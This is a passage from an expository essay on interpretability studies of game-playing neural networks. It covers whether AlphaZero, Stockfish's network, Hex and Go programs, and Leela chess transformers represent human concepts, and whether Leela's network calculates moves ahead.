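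The weights that McGrath and colleagues obtained, averaged over three training runs, were close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 steps. Nobody had given AlphaZero those values, so they are more than a human convention. But any network that forecasts results well should produce similar weights, however it makes its forecasts, because players with an extra rook usually win. The textbook values are a fair summary of how the network's forecasts vary with material, but they don't show that the network makes those forecasts by adding up pieces.

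In a second version, the team used six of Stockfish's broader terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. These results, together with the probes and the network's opening choices, give a rough timeline.

| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0 | All first moves are about equally likely, and none of the six terms helps to predict the value |
| 2,000 | Material and space start to help |
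| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to help, but only a little |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learns most of what it will know about material |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The policy settles on a few standard openings |
| From 32,000 | Many concepts become much easier to read, and king safety, threats and mobility gain weight |
| 64,000 | The probe for Stockfish's total score passes an r² of 0.75 |
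| 128,000 | Piece values are close to the conventional ones |

All of this happened in roughly the first eighth of the run. A ChessBase article on the study adds that material became less important later in training, while king safety became more important. It calls this development surprisingly human-like, since beginners also start by counting pieces and only later learn what else matters. A simpler explanation may be that a difference in material is easy to compute from the board and predicts the result well, so almost any learner would find it early. King safety depends on the way many pieces work together, and it is of little use to a player who is still giving pieces away.

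### Concepts that faded

A few concepts became harder to read as AlphaZero improved. After 100,000 training steps, the probes predicted Stockfish's material score less accurately from the later layers. Imbalance, Stockfish's correction for combinations of pieces such as a pair of bishops, was readable in the early layers but not in the last one. The probe's agreement with Stockfish's formula for threats rose and then fell. Some other concepts never became readable.

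McGrath and colleagues give two possible explanations for a drop. The network may use a concept in its early layers and then discard it, or it may keep the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. To illustrate the second, suppose two activations can each be 0 or 1, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is 1. The activations determine the concept completely, but if all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting weighted sum predicts one half every time, which gives an r² of 0. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a real case from work on language models, in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

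The first explanation is plausible for material. Counting pieces takes only a simple sum over the raw board, so the information is already in the input, and the last layers need only its consequences for choosing a move and forecasting the result. Something similar may be true of imbalance. Its weight in predicting the value rose slightly at 32,000 steps and soon returned to about zero, which suggests that the network made little use of it.

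The fall in the probe's score for threats could have a third explanation. AlphaZero may have developed a better sense of which threats matter, and so agreed less with Stockfish 8's simplified formula. Non-linear probes, or a more accurate definition of a threat, could help distinguish these possibilities.

Most of the concepts that AlphaZero learned reached a plateau and stayed there. The rise and fall for threats looks like the right-hand side of Olah's curve, where a model moves from human concepts to its own. Material also faded, but only in the later layers. A few declining concepts in one training run are not much evidence for a general trend.

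### The positions with a queen to take

The team also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. For the best probe, at layer 10 of the fully trained network, they picked out the worst 0.05 per cent of the 30,000 test positions, or about 15. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

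Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's, and White can take back. A simple material count gives White −9, but one move later the material is level. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to account for this, because Stockfish's search follows a series of captures to the end before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. A probe that reads the network's activations would then predict a value closer to 0 than to −9, and the researchers would record a large error.

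McGrath and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They see further signs of look-ahead in the probe for threats of checkmate in one move. Its score kept rising throughout the network instead of levelling off around layer 10, so the later layers may still have been computing the opponent's possible next moves.

If they are right, r² falls short of 1 partly because the network takes more into account than the formula does. Twelve positions can't explain much of the gap. Less extreme cases, such as a knight that White is about to win back, may be more common, but the study doesn't measure how much they contribute.

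### Readable, but used?

Studies of language models suggest that training can produce a concept the network has no use for, as a by-product of learning something else. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a certain property of the sentence was the same in every example and so couldn't help with the task. They could still train probes to read that property from the models.

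In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties such as a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They then measured how its predictions changed. How accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model depended on it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a newer language model. The researchers took a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the model's activations, and split those activations into thousands of features. Removing 16 to 54 of the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer switched that answer between "true" and "false" on 13 to 27 per cent of statements. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed about 6 per cent of answers, and removing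 random ones changed 1 per cent. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), likewise warns that a model's later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode.

The AlphaZero study includes no such intervention. The regression from concepts to value comes closest because it involves the network's output, but it also shows only a correlation. A network that recognized thousands of particular attacking patterns without ever computing king safety would still give low values to positions with an exposed king. By the standards set out earlier, the study provides good evidence that many human concepts can be read from AlphaZero, but it leaves open whether the network uses them.

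### Kramnik's view of the games

Kramnik instead looked at how AlphaZero played. The team took versions of the program from four points in one training run and had them play 100-game matches. Before seeing any of the study's other results, Kramnik described how the versions' play differed.

AlphaZero's version from training step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000. Kramnik thought the weaker version valued the pieces only crudely. In complicated positions it entered exchanges that lost material, and the stronger version exploited this.

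The version from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought the main difference was in king safety, especially where the two sides had different kinds of pieces. The older version underestimated attacks on its own king and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks.

In the last match, the version from step 128,000 evaluated more accurately which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material. Kramnik noticed less difference in quiet positions and endgames. The published result of 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses accounts for only 80 of the 100 games.

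Kramnik's order, material first and king safety later, matches the regressions. He hadn't seen their results, so the agreement is some evidence for that order. The evidence is limited because strong players explain most decisive games by material and king safety, and Kramnik might have described a network with quite different internal concepts in the same terms.

The match results also give some indication of how much the concepts leave out. Under the Elo formula, the 89 per cent score in the second match implies a lead of about 360 points, and the 80 reported games of the third imply a lead of about 215. So AlphaZero gained about 200 points between steps 64,000 and 128,000, after the probes had stopped getting better at predicting Stockfish's total score. Some of that gain may come from more accurate versions of the same concepts, as Kramnik's comments on attacks suggest. The probes can't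 detect such an improvement, because their target is a fixed formula from a program that AlphaZero was stronger than by the end of its training.

### Openings

If chess concepts come from the game itself, one might expect AlphaZero to discover openings in the same order as people did. The researchers compared the two histories by measuring the variety of first moves. They used entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

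where each p is the probability of one move. If all 20 legal first moves are equally likely, the entropy is 4.32 bits. If one move is certain, it is 0. An entropy of H bits represents as much variety as an even choice among 2 to the power H moves.

The entropy of AlphaZero's first-move policy fell from 4.32 bits at the start of training to an average of 2.86 after a million steps, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. Human first moves instead became more varied over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, their entropy was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level games, equivalent to an even choice among between three and four moves.

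The contrast may be weak evidence about how people and networks think because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, the human records reflect the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's history starts when it was a complete beginner. A person who had never seen a game might also try all 20 moves. AlphaZero's final policy favored the queen's pawn, but the researchers advise against reading much into this because self-play games are quick and have added randomness.

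AlphaZero learned its openings in a short period. Its opening choices were close to random until about step 25,000. Within about 10,000 more steps, or 1 per cent of its training, it learned that advancing the king's pawn is a sensible first move. Four standard replies to that move had 20 per cent of the policy's probability at the start, as expected by chance for four of 20 possible moves, and 80 per cent by step 60,000. The researchers suggest that the network had by then learned the concepts it needed to recognize a good opening. The timing is consistent with this, but too much improved during those steps to tell which change caused which.

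Separate training runs did not all settle on the same openings. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, White's third move brings a bishop to b5, where it attacks a black knight. Black's two main replies are to move a pawn to a6 or to play the other knight to f6, which is the Berlin defence. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse. Kramnik championed it at the highest level, and many now consider the two moves equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and recorded the policy's probabilities for Black's reply:

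| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Each run came to strongly prefer one of the two moves, and the runs split evenly between them. Self-play probably magnifies small early differences. If the policy happens to favor a move, the search explores it more, so the move appears in more training games and becomes still more likely. Nothing corrects this preference if the alternative is no better.

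This matters for the convergence claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis. Networks from different runs could choose different moves when two are equally good and still value a rook the same, because misjudging a rook loses games. If so, heuristics about material should appear in every strong self-taught network, while advice on a particular opening might appear in only half of them.

### How surprising are the results?

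The writer Gwern Branwen, in an online discussion of the study, argued that it would have been shocking if nobody could relate AlphaZero's internals to human concepts. People invented chess and have studied it for centuries, and the best grandmasters still often agree with AlphaZero's moves. Gwern was more concerned about what remained unexplained, since r² is well short of 1 even for the concepts that count as interpretable, and there is little reason to think that a stronger program would close the gap. Gwern also noted that tests on normal games reveal little about how a network behaves when an opponent tries to exploit its weaknesses.

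In the same discussion, one of the study's authors wrote that the paper did little actual interpretation and mainly examined whether interpretation should be possible in principle. By that standard the study succeeded. Weighted sums could pick out a pinned pawn or a threatened checkmate in AlphaZero's network, which was not guaranteed for a network trained without human games. Gwern's argument is a reason not to assume the same will hold in fields where people are less competent than they are at chess.

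*[Linkpost] Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, called the study a significant advance but pointed out that it depends on concepts that people can write as code. Chess programmers had spent decades writing such code, but in less precise fields, people may be unable to write a reliable test for a concept.

The researchers did try one method that needs no list of concepts, non-negative matrix factorization. It breaks a network's activations into a small number of recurring patterns that can be added together but never subtracted. When the researchers displayed these patterns on the board, some were easy to recognize, such as one that marked threats from the opponent's pieces and another that marked good moves for the player. But most patterns in the later layers had no obvious meaning. McGrath told ChessBase that "there are loads of factors we don't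 understand yet".

Scores for human concepts also level off or fall in those later layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that their concepts mainly cover the earlier part of the network, and that the later part either selects moves or computes features that were not on their list. They write that understanding the later part will require new ways of discovering concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* later took up this task by searching the program for ideas unknown to human players.

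## Do other strong networks hold the same concepts?

AlphaZero's concepts might partly reflect its design. If they come from chess itself, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, other strong chess networks should have them too, and networks for other games should have comparable ones. Researchers have since looked for such concepts in Stockfish's NNUE, in programs for Hex and Go, and in several chess transformers. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits its input into pieces called tokens and processes each token using information from the others.

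### Two scores for the same position

Stockfish 14.1 still contained both the handcrafted evaluation and the network, so it could score any position in two ways. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, collected both scores for 100,000 positions, without search, and estimated the value of each piece from each set of scores. Both sets of piece values were close to the textbook values, and in both the pieces lost value relative to pawns as the game went on. In line with standard chess teaching, the network also gave higher scores, other things being equal, to a side with two bishops, connected rooks or control of an open file, and to a side whose opponent had doubled pawns.

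They then tried to rebuild the network's score as a weighted sum of the 13 concepts in the handcrafted evaluation, and measured each concept's contribution by its Shapley value. Suppose material alone gives an r² of 0.5, king safety alone gives 0.2, and the two together give 0.6. Material adds 0.5 if it goes in first and 0.4 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. King safety adds 0.2 if first and 0.1 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.6, the r² of both concepts together.

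| Concept | Handcrafted score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (mainly, whether the ending is hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Seven others, including threats and space | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.749 |

The first column must add up to 1, because the handcrafted score is the sum of these terms. The second column implies that the old concepts explain about 75 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. But Pálsson and Björnsson write elsewhere that they explain less than half, and don't reconcile the two figures. On either figure, the concepts leave at least a quarter of the variance unexplained, so they don't fully account for the network's judgment.

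King safety changed the most. Its contribution is less than a quarter of what it was in the handcrafted evaluation, and probes could not recover the old formula well from the network. To find out why, the researchers examined positions where the two evaluations favored opposite sides. The handcrafted evaluation often exaggerated the danger from a queen or rook that could immediately attack the king, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. They conclude that the network has found a better way to assess king safety. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from inspecting examples, and they did not locate the better method inside the network.

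Every concept was easier for the probes to read after the network's first hidden layer than at its input. The score for "winnable", the second most important concept in the table, more than quadrupled, while the score for space, which explains almost nothing in the network's output, hardly rose. One would expect this if training mainly builds up the concepts that help predict the result.

The network also detected forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the handcrafted evaluation could detect only with search. McGrath and colleagues had linked a similar ability in AlphaZero to its network learning a policy along with a value. Stockfish's network has no policy, so learning one can't be necessary. The ability more likely comes from the training data. The early networks learned to predict scores from a search, so a fork that would win a piece two moves later already affected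 the score.

The same history makes Stockfish's agreement with human concepts weaker evidence for convergence, because human rules may have shaped some of its training scores. Self-taught programs for other games don't have this problem.

### Hex: did search or the network come first?

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The bridge is the simplest of the useful patterns players learn. It consists of two stones that don't touch but share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

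Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked for nine such patterns in an AlphaZero-style program at 21 points in its training. They paired each probe with a test of play, on boards where the program would lose unless it used the pattern correctly. As a control for the probes, they used boards with the cells rearranged in the same way every time, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns.

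By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all seven patterns that help to connect stones. The other two patterns mark cells that a player should leave alone. A dead cell, for example, can't affect the result, whichever player fills it. The fully trained program still filled such cells in 25 per cent of the tests, and the probes for these two patterns also scored lower. The researchers attribute this to training that rewarded the program for winning, however long it took. In one position where it could have won immediately, it usually chose a move that won later. Avoiding wasted moves helps people, who may still go wrong, but makes no difference to a program whose win is already safe.

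Scores on the tests of play started to improve before scores on the probes did, and the program passed the tests of play earlier with search than with its policy alone. Lovering and colleagues infer that search discovers the concepts and that the network learns them later, as training pushes its policy toward the moves the search chose. If so, a heuristic in such a program begins as a result that search calculates and the network then stores for reuse.

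The order of events is less certain than it looks. Both measures finished improving near the end of training. The researchers counted each as starting to improve once it rose 5 per cent above its baseline, a threshold that may be easier to reach on one measure than on the other. A program that searches can also pass these tests without any concept. The boards are close to the end of the game, so it may calculate that every other reply loses. The researchers acknowledge that all the tests could be read as "block the chain that is about to win". The later success of the policy alone is better evidence, since it uses no search.

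Repeating the work on three other networks, with two, four and eight layers, gave the same main trends. Human patterns therefore don't depend on one particular shape of network, at least in Hex. But the four networks had nearly equal ratings, so the comparison can't show what happens as programs get stronger.

### Go and the vocabulary of commentators

Many ideas in Go, such as *sente* (roughly, having the initiative), are too vague to write as code. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) avoided having to define them by using comments that volunteer reviewers had written on 9,524 games. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment on a position.

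They compared two networks. One learned by imitating moves from 228,000 games and reached about 1900 Elo on a Go server, a good amateur level. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned by reinforcement, as AlphaGo Zero did, and is much stronger. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

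The word "pincer", an attack on a stone approaching a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Eye", an empty point surrounded by stones of one color, scored 0.67 in the amateur network and 0.73 in the stronger one. "Force" scored only 0.58 in both, probably because it is also an ordinary word. Across all the words, the two networks' scores correlated at 0.97, and most words scored slightly higher in the stronger network.

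The much stronger network did no worse, which suggests that human concepts don't fade with strength. However, two networks are a small sample, and these two also differed in design, training and input. Comments are also noisy labels, because reviewers often leave out what both players can see. The average scores were 0.96 and 0.98 for patterns that the researchers could define by rules, such as walls and ladders, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for words.

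In both networks, the rule-based patterns were easiest to decode from the early layers, and the commentators' words from the later ones. This may be because commentators mention an eye when it matters to the move, so their words depend more on what is relevant than on what is on the board. The later layers are closer to the choice of move, so information about relevance would plausibly be found there.

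### Do human concepts fade in the later layers?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers studied an 18-layer chess transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed four of its layers for six strategic concepts: open files and diagonals, knight outposts, control of the center, pawn play in the center, and pawn advances on each side of the board. The positions came from a set of 1,500 that experts had labeled by theme.

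In the early layers, the probes recognized concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that help a model win diverge from human thinking, and that a model grows more alien as it gets better at chess.

But they tested only one model. Layers 2 and 15 are stages of a single calculation, and the network needs both to choose a move, so layer 15 is not a stronger player than layer 2. A concept may be hard to read in the late layers because the network has already used it, as with AlphaZero's material score. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that patterns that could win at once were easiest to read in the last layers, while those useful only for later were easiest to read in the middle layers. All six chess concepts are long-term, so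 the Hex results would predict a late decline.

The probes may also have missed information that was still there. Two of the three types read only the token from which the network computes its output for a chosen move. By layer 15, that token may hold little besides the output, while information about outposts remains in the tokens for the squares. The third type, a small neural network that read all 79 tokens, should have found such information, yet it did worst:

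| Type of probe | Accuracy on ordinary chess, six concepts |
|---|---|
| Sparse concept vector, one token | 77–86% |
| Logistic regression, one token | 71–82% |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 57–67% |

The third probe could imitate the second by ignoring all the other tokens, so its lower scores suggest that the researchers had too few positions to fit it well. McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 positions for each probe. Lomasov and colleagues also do not report a probe on the raw board, so some of the early accuracy may come from information that is obvious in the input, such as where the pawns stand.

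The same researchers tested whether the concepts carry over to Chess960, the variant with a shuffled starting position. Experts labeled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes fitted on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960. For knight outposts, the accuracy of the best type of probe fell from 84 to 72 per cent. The paper's summary gives the loss as 10 to 20 per cent, but in its full results the 18 losses range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. With 40 positions that show a concept and 40 that don't, an accuracy of 72 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, so no single loss is strong evidence, although accuracy fell in all 18 cases.

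Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network memorizes familiar patterns instead of learning principles. The network does play much worse in Chess960, which supports their view. But the probes could equally be at fault, since they might have relied on details typical of ordinary games. Probes fitted only on Chess960 positions avoid that problem, but with so few positions to learn from, they often did even worse.

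A probe also can't show what a layer would contribute to play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) converts each layer's activations into preferences among moves, then measures how those moves would change Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, such as king safety. This shows which concepts a layer's move preferences favor, whether or not a probe can detect those concepts.

### Features without a list

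Sparse features, like the factorization that McGrath and colleagues tried on AlphaZero, need no list of human concepts or words. A single number in a network's activations often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to express the same information as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

output of a layer ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity that the second network has learned, and each a is the strength of that pattern in the current position. The method forces nearly all the a's to be zero, so only a few patterns describe each position. Each entry in the dictionary is a sparse feature. To interpret one, researchers collect the positions where it is strongest and look for what those positions have in common. *Position* (2025), a paper on this method, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond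 to the presence or absence of a single concept.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the method to every layer of BT4, a Leela network. Without search, BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2100. The researchers extracted nearly half a million features of two types. One type describes how a layer moves information between squares, and the other describes how it processes information on a square. In each layer, 30 features of each type are active on any square.

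Three chess players then rated samples of features from 1 to 5 for consistency, meaning how well the squares where a feature was active fitted together. Features that process information on a square averaged 4.15 and those that move it averaged 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original neurons. The players also judged the features more complex than the neurons, so simplicity doesn't explain the features' higher consistency.

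For 21 features, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule that a computer could check for each one's proposed meaning. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature was active.

| Proposed meaning of the feature on a square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece here | 97% | 87% |
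| The players can exchange queens here | 75% | 50% |
| A check will cost the player a rook or queen | 72% | 12% |
| The enemy queen threatens checkmate here | 67% | 10% |

The simple meanings fit almost perfectly, but the tactical ones fit only partly. Low recall may mean that the network divides a human concept into finer ones. It might have separate features for different kinds of checkmate threat, each covering a small share of the cases. But a third of the last feature's activations don't fit the rule, so its name is at best approximate. None of the 21 features is a strategic concept like those Lomasov and colleagues looked for. Most concern where the pieces are, how they move and what they attack.

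Steering showed that the network uses at least some of these features. In one position, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 29 per cent. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers switched it on for h7, where it had been inactive, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9 per cent, as expected if the network now treated the pawn as defended. Much less intuitively, removing the feature for White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability to 91 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the network giving too much weight to defense. A person can easily describe this feature but would be unlikely to guess its effect.

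Lin and colleagues don't report what share of the half million features they could name, and they acknowledge that some were hard to interpret. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough figure. The Chessformer design is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and it made Leela more than 100 Elo stronger. It also lets researchers see which squares a feature is active on, which clarified some features that had seemed meaningless when they looked at whole positions.

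The researchers extracted 8,192 features from two layers, set out to label the first 20 in each, and published captions for 38. The order of features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample. Of the 38, 31 (82 per cent) have a meaning, six are marked as not interpretable, and one is marked as only partly interpretable. With such a small sample, the true share with a meaning could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds to nine tenths. Some captions are standard chess ideas, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, or a square that blocks an enemy pawn. Others are more specific, such as a square next to a corner rook, and a few combine things with no obvious connection.

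The figure probably overstates how many of the concepts in strong engines humans can describe. The features came from Maia-3, a Chessformer network that predicts human moves, and not from the version that plays for Leela. A network trained to imitate people is likely to represent what people notice. Monroe and colleagues also chose the two layers partly because early checks suggested they were the easiest to interpret, and their captions describe only the strongest activations. The BT4 results show that a reasonable caption can fit the other activations badly.

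### The missing experiment

None of these studies ran the same probes on fully trained networks that differ only in strength. The closest evidence comes from probing a single network at successive stages of training. In Hex, probe accuracy rose along with the program's rating. In AlphaZero, probe accuracy rose for most concepts and then levelled off. There was no general decline in either run, but these results don't show what probes would find in a much stronger network.

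*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, November 2026) varied strength within a single network. Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3, takes a player's rating as part of its input and predicts the move a player of that rating would make. The study probed it for 172 chess concepts at 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, using positions where the network blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at the highest. Average probe accuracy stayed near 96 per cent throughout, and a probe fitted at one setting worked at the others.

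The moves changed far more than the concepts did. In the lowest band of ratings, the network chose the best move in 14 per cent of positions, compared with 89 per cent between 1800 and 1999. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the network's activations into moves, raised the lowest band's figure to 83 per cent. The activations already contained the information needed for the better move, but at the low setting the network did not use it. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) also varies skill within one fixed network, and links higher settings to deeper layers.

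These results show that play can improve greatly while the readable concepts stay the same. They can't show whether stronger engines have fewer human concepts, because Maia-2 uses the same weights at every setting. Those weights must include the knowledge needed to imitate strong players, even if that knowledge could go unused when the model imitates weak ones. The settings are also all well below grandmaster level, so on Olah's curve they would fall before the point where concepts are supposed to become alien.

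The 270-million-parameter transformer and its smaller versions, with 9 million and 136 million parameters, form a better series for this test. Monroe and colleagues rate the 9-, 136- and 270-million-parameter networks at 2044, 2257 and 2299 Elo respectively without search, on their own scale for comparing networks. If stronger play makes concepts less human, each network's best probe score across its layers should fall from the smallest network to the largest. The range of 255 Elo is modest, and the test would need far more positions than Lomasov and colleagues had, along with probes on the raw board. But it would compare players of different strength, which comparing layers cannot do.

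## Does a strong network act on heuristics or calculate ahead?

A probe can find a concept that a network never uses, so researchers test for use by changing part of the network's calculation and checking whether its choice of move changes. They have done most of this work on one of Leela's networks, a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. They run it without search, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

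A strong network might choose moves by heuristics about the current position, such as favoring any knight move that attacks two pieces at once. Or it might represent the moves that would follow and base its choice on them, which researchers call look-ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated which of these Leela's network does.

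### Patching and ablation

In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates by moving from d4 to h4. The network finds the knight move. To see where it stores the information it needs, the researchers used activation patching. They made a "corrupted" copy of the position with one small change, on h6, that greatly altered the network's choice. They ran the network on both positions and saved the activations. Then they ran it on the original position again, replacing the activations of one square at one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If the knight move's probability drops sharply, the network needed information stored in that square's activations at that layer.

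In the early layers, the most important square was h6, where the two positions differ. In the late layers it was g6, because the network computes a move's probability from the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. In the middle layers it was h4, although a rook is useless there until Black has taken the knight.

Ablation removes part of the network's computation instead of swapping it. A transformer moves information between squares through components called attention heads. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, that control how much information passes from one square to the other. In the knight puzzle, a researcher can set the weight from h4 to g6 to zero without changing anything else. If the knight move becomes less likely, the network was using information from h4 to judge a move to g6.

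### The third move

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where look-ahead was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the 22,500 that the larger Leela network solved but a smaller one could not. They count each side's turn as a move, so the "third move" is the player's second, such as the rook move to h4.

The researchers measured effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They compared this with the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's destination and the corrupted square. This effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

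One of the network's 360 attention heads, the twelfth in layer 12, had a far larger effect than any other. In 30 per cent of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a probability falling from 50 per cent to 18. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time".

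Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. A rook head, for example, could pass information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers took the heads that matched the piece making that move and stopped them from passing information out of the move's destination square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

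Finally, the team trained a probe to predict the third move's destination, given the first move's. It was right in 92 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The choice of puzzles favored the probe, since the network had solved all of them and each had a single best line. Still, the three kinds of evidence support one another. They indicate that the network contains information about the third move, that its play depends on this information, and that a specific head carries it to where the network chooses its move.

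These results don't show that the network looks ahead in every position. The researchers chose hard tactical puzzles, and their filter favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83 per cent of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. In a quiet position, the network may well rely on heuristics alone.

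### Longer lines and competing ones

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. A probe could locate it more often in the trained network than in an untrained one, but with low accuracy.

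The effect was strongest for the player's move after the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, as with the rook move after the capture on g6. It was weakest when the player moves to the square the opponent has just moved to, as in a recapture. The head in layer 12 mattered most in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in the rest.

Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and the network gave each a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other. Lin and colleagues found that BT4, a newer Leela network, processes its candidate moves largely in parallel, which is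 compatible with Cruz's result.

Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two are hard to separate in people too. A player who has seen many attacks on a castled king may remember "give up the knight to open the file for the rook" as a single pattern that includes the later moves. A network with thousands of such patterns in its weights would also need information from h4 to judge a move to g6.

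A general look-ahead procedure should at least reuse its parts, and some evidence suggests that the network does this. The head in layer 12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or in moves three to five, and the rook heads follow a rook's moves from whatever square it stands on. Researchers have also found learned planning in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. But a network with 15 layers can perform only a fixed number of steps for each position, so its look-ahead is much more limited than the engine's search.

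### Reading a move from every layer

If a network can look ahead, its heuristics might be redundant, or they might compete with the lookahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied this on the same Leela network. They used the logit lens, a method that reads a move from an intermediate layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the activations on to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities.

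In one puzzle, Black wins by giving up a knight on g3 with check. White's pawn has to take it, and Black's rook then gives checkmate on h6. The network's most likely moves are nearly all queen moves before the first layer, then captures in the first few layers. At layers 9 and 10, the top choice is a queen check that loses the queen for nothing. At layer 12, it is the rook move to h6, played too early. The knight sacrifice, briefly the top choice at layer 6, becomes the top choice again at layer 13 and finishes with a probability of 87.5 per cent.

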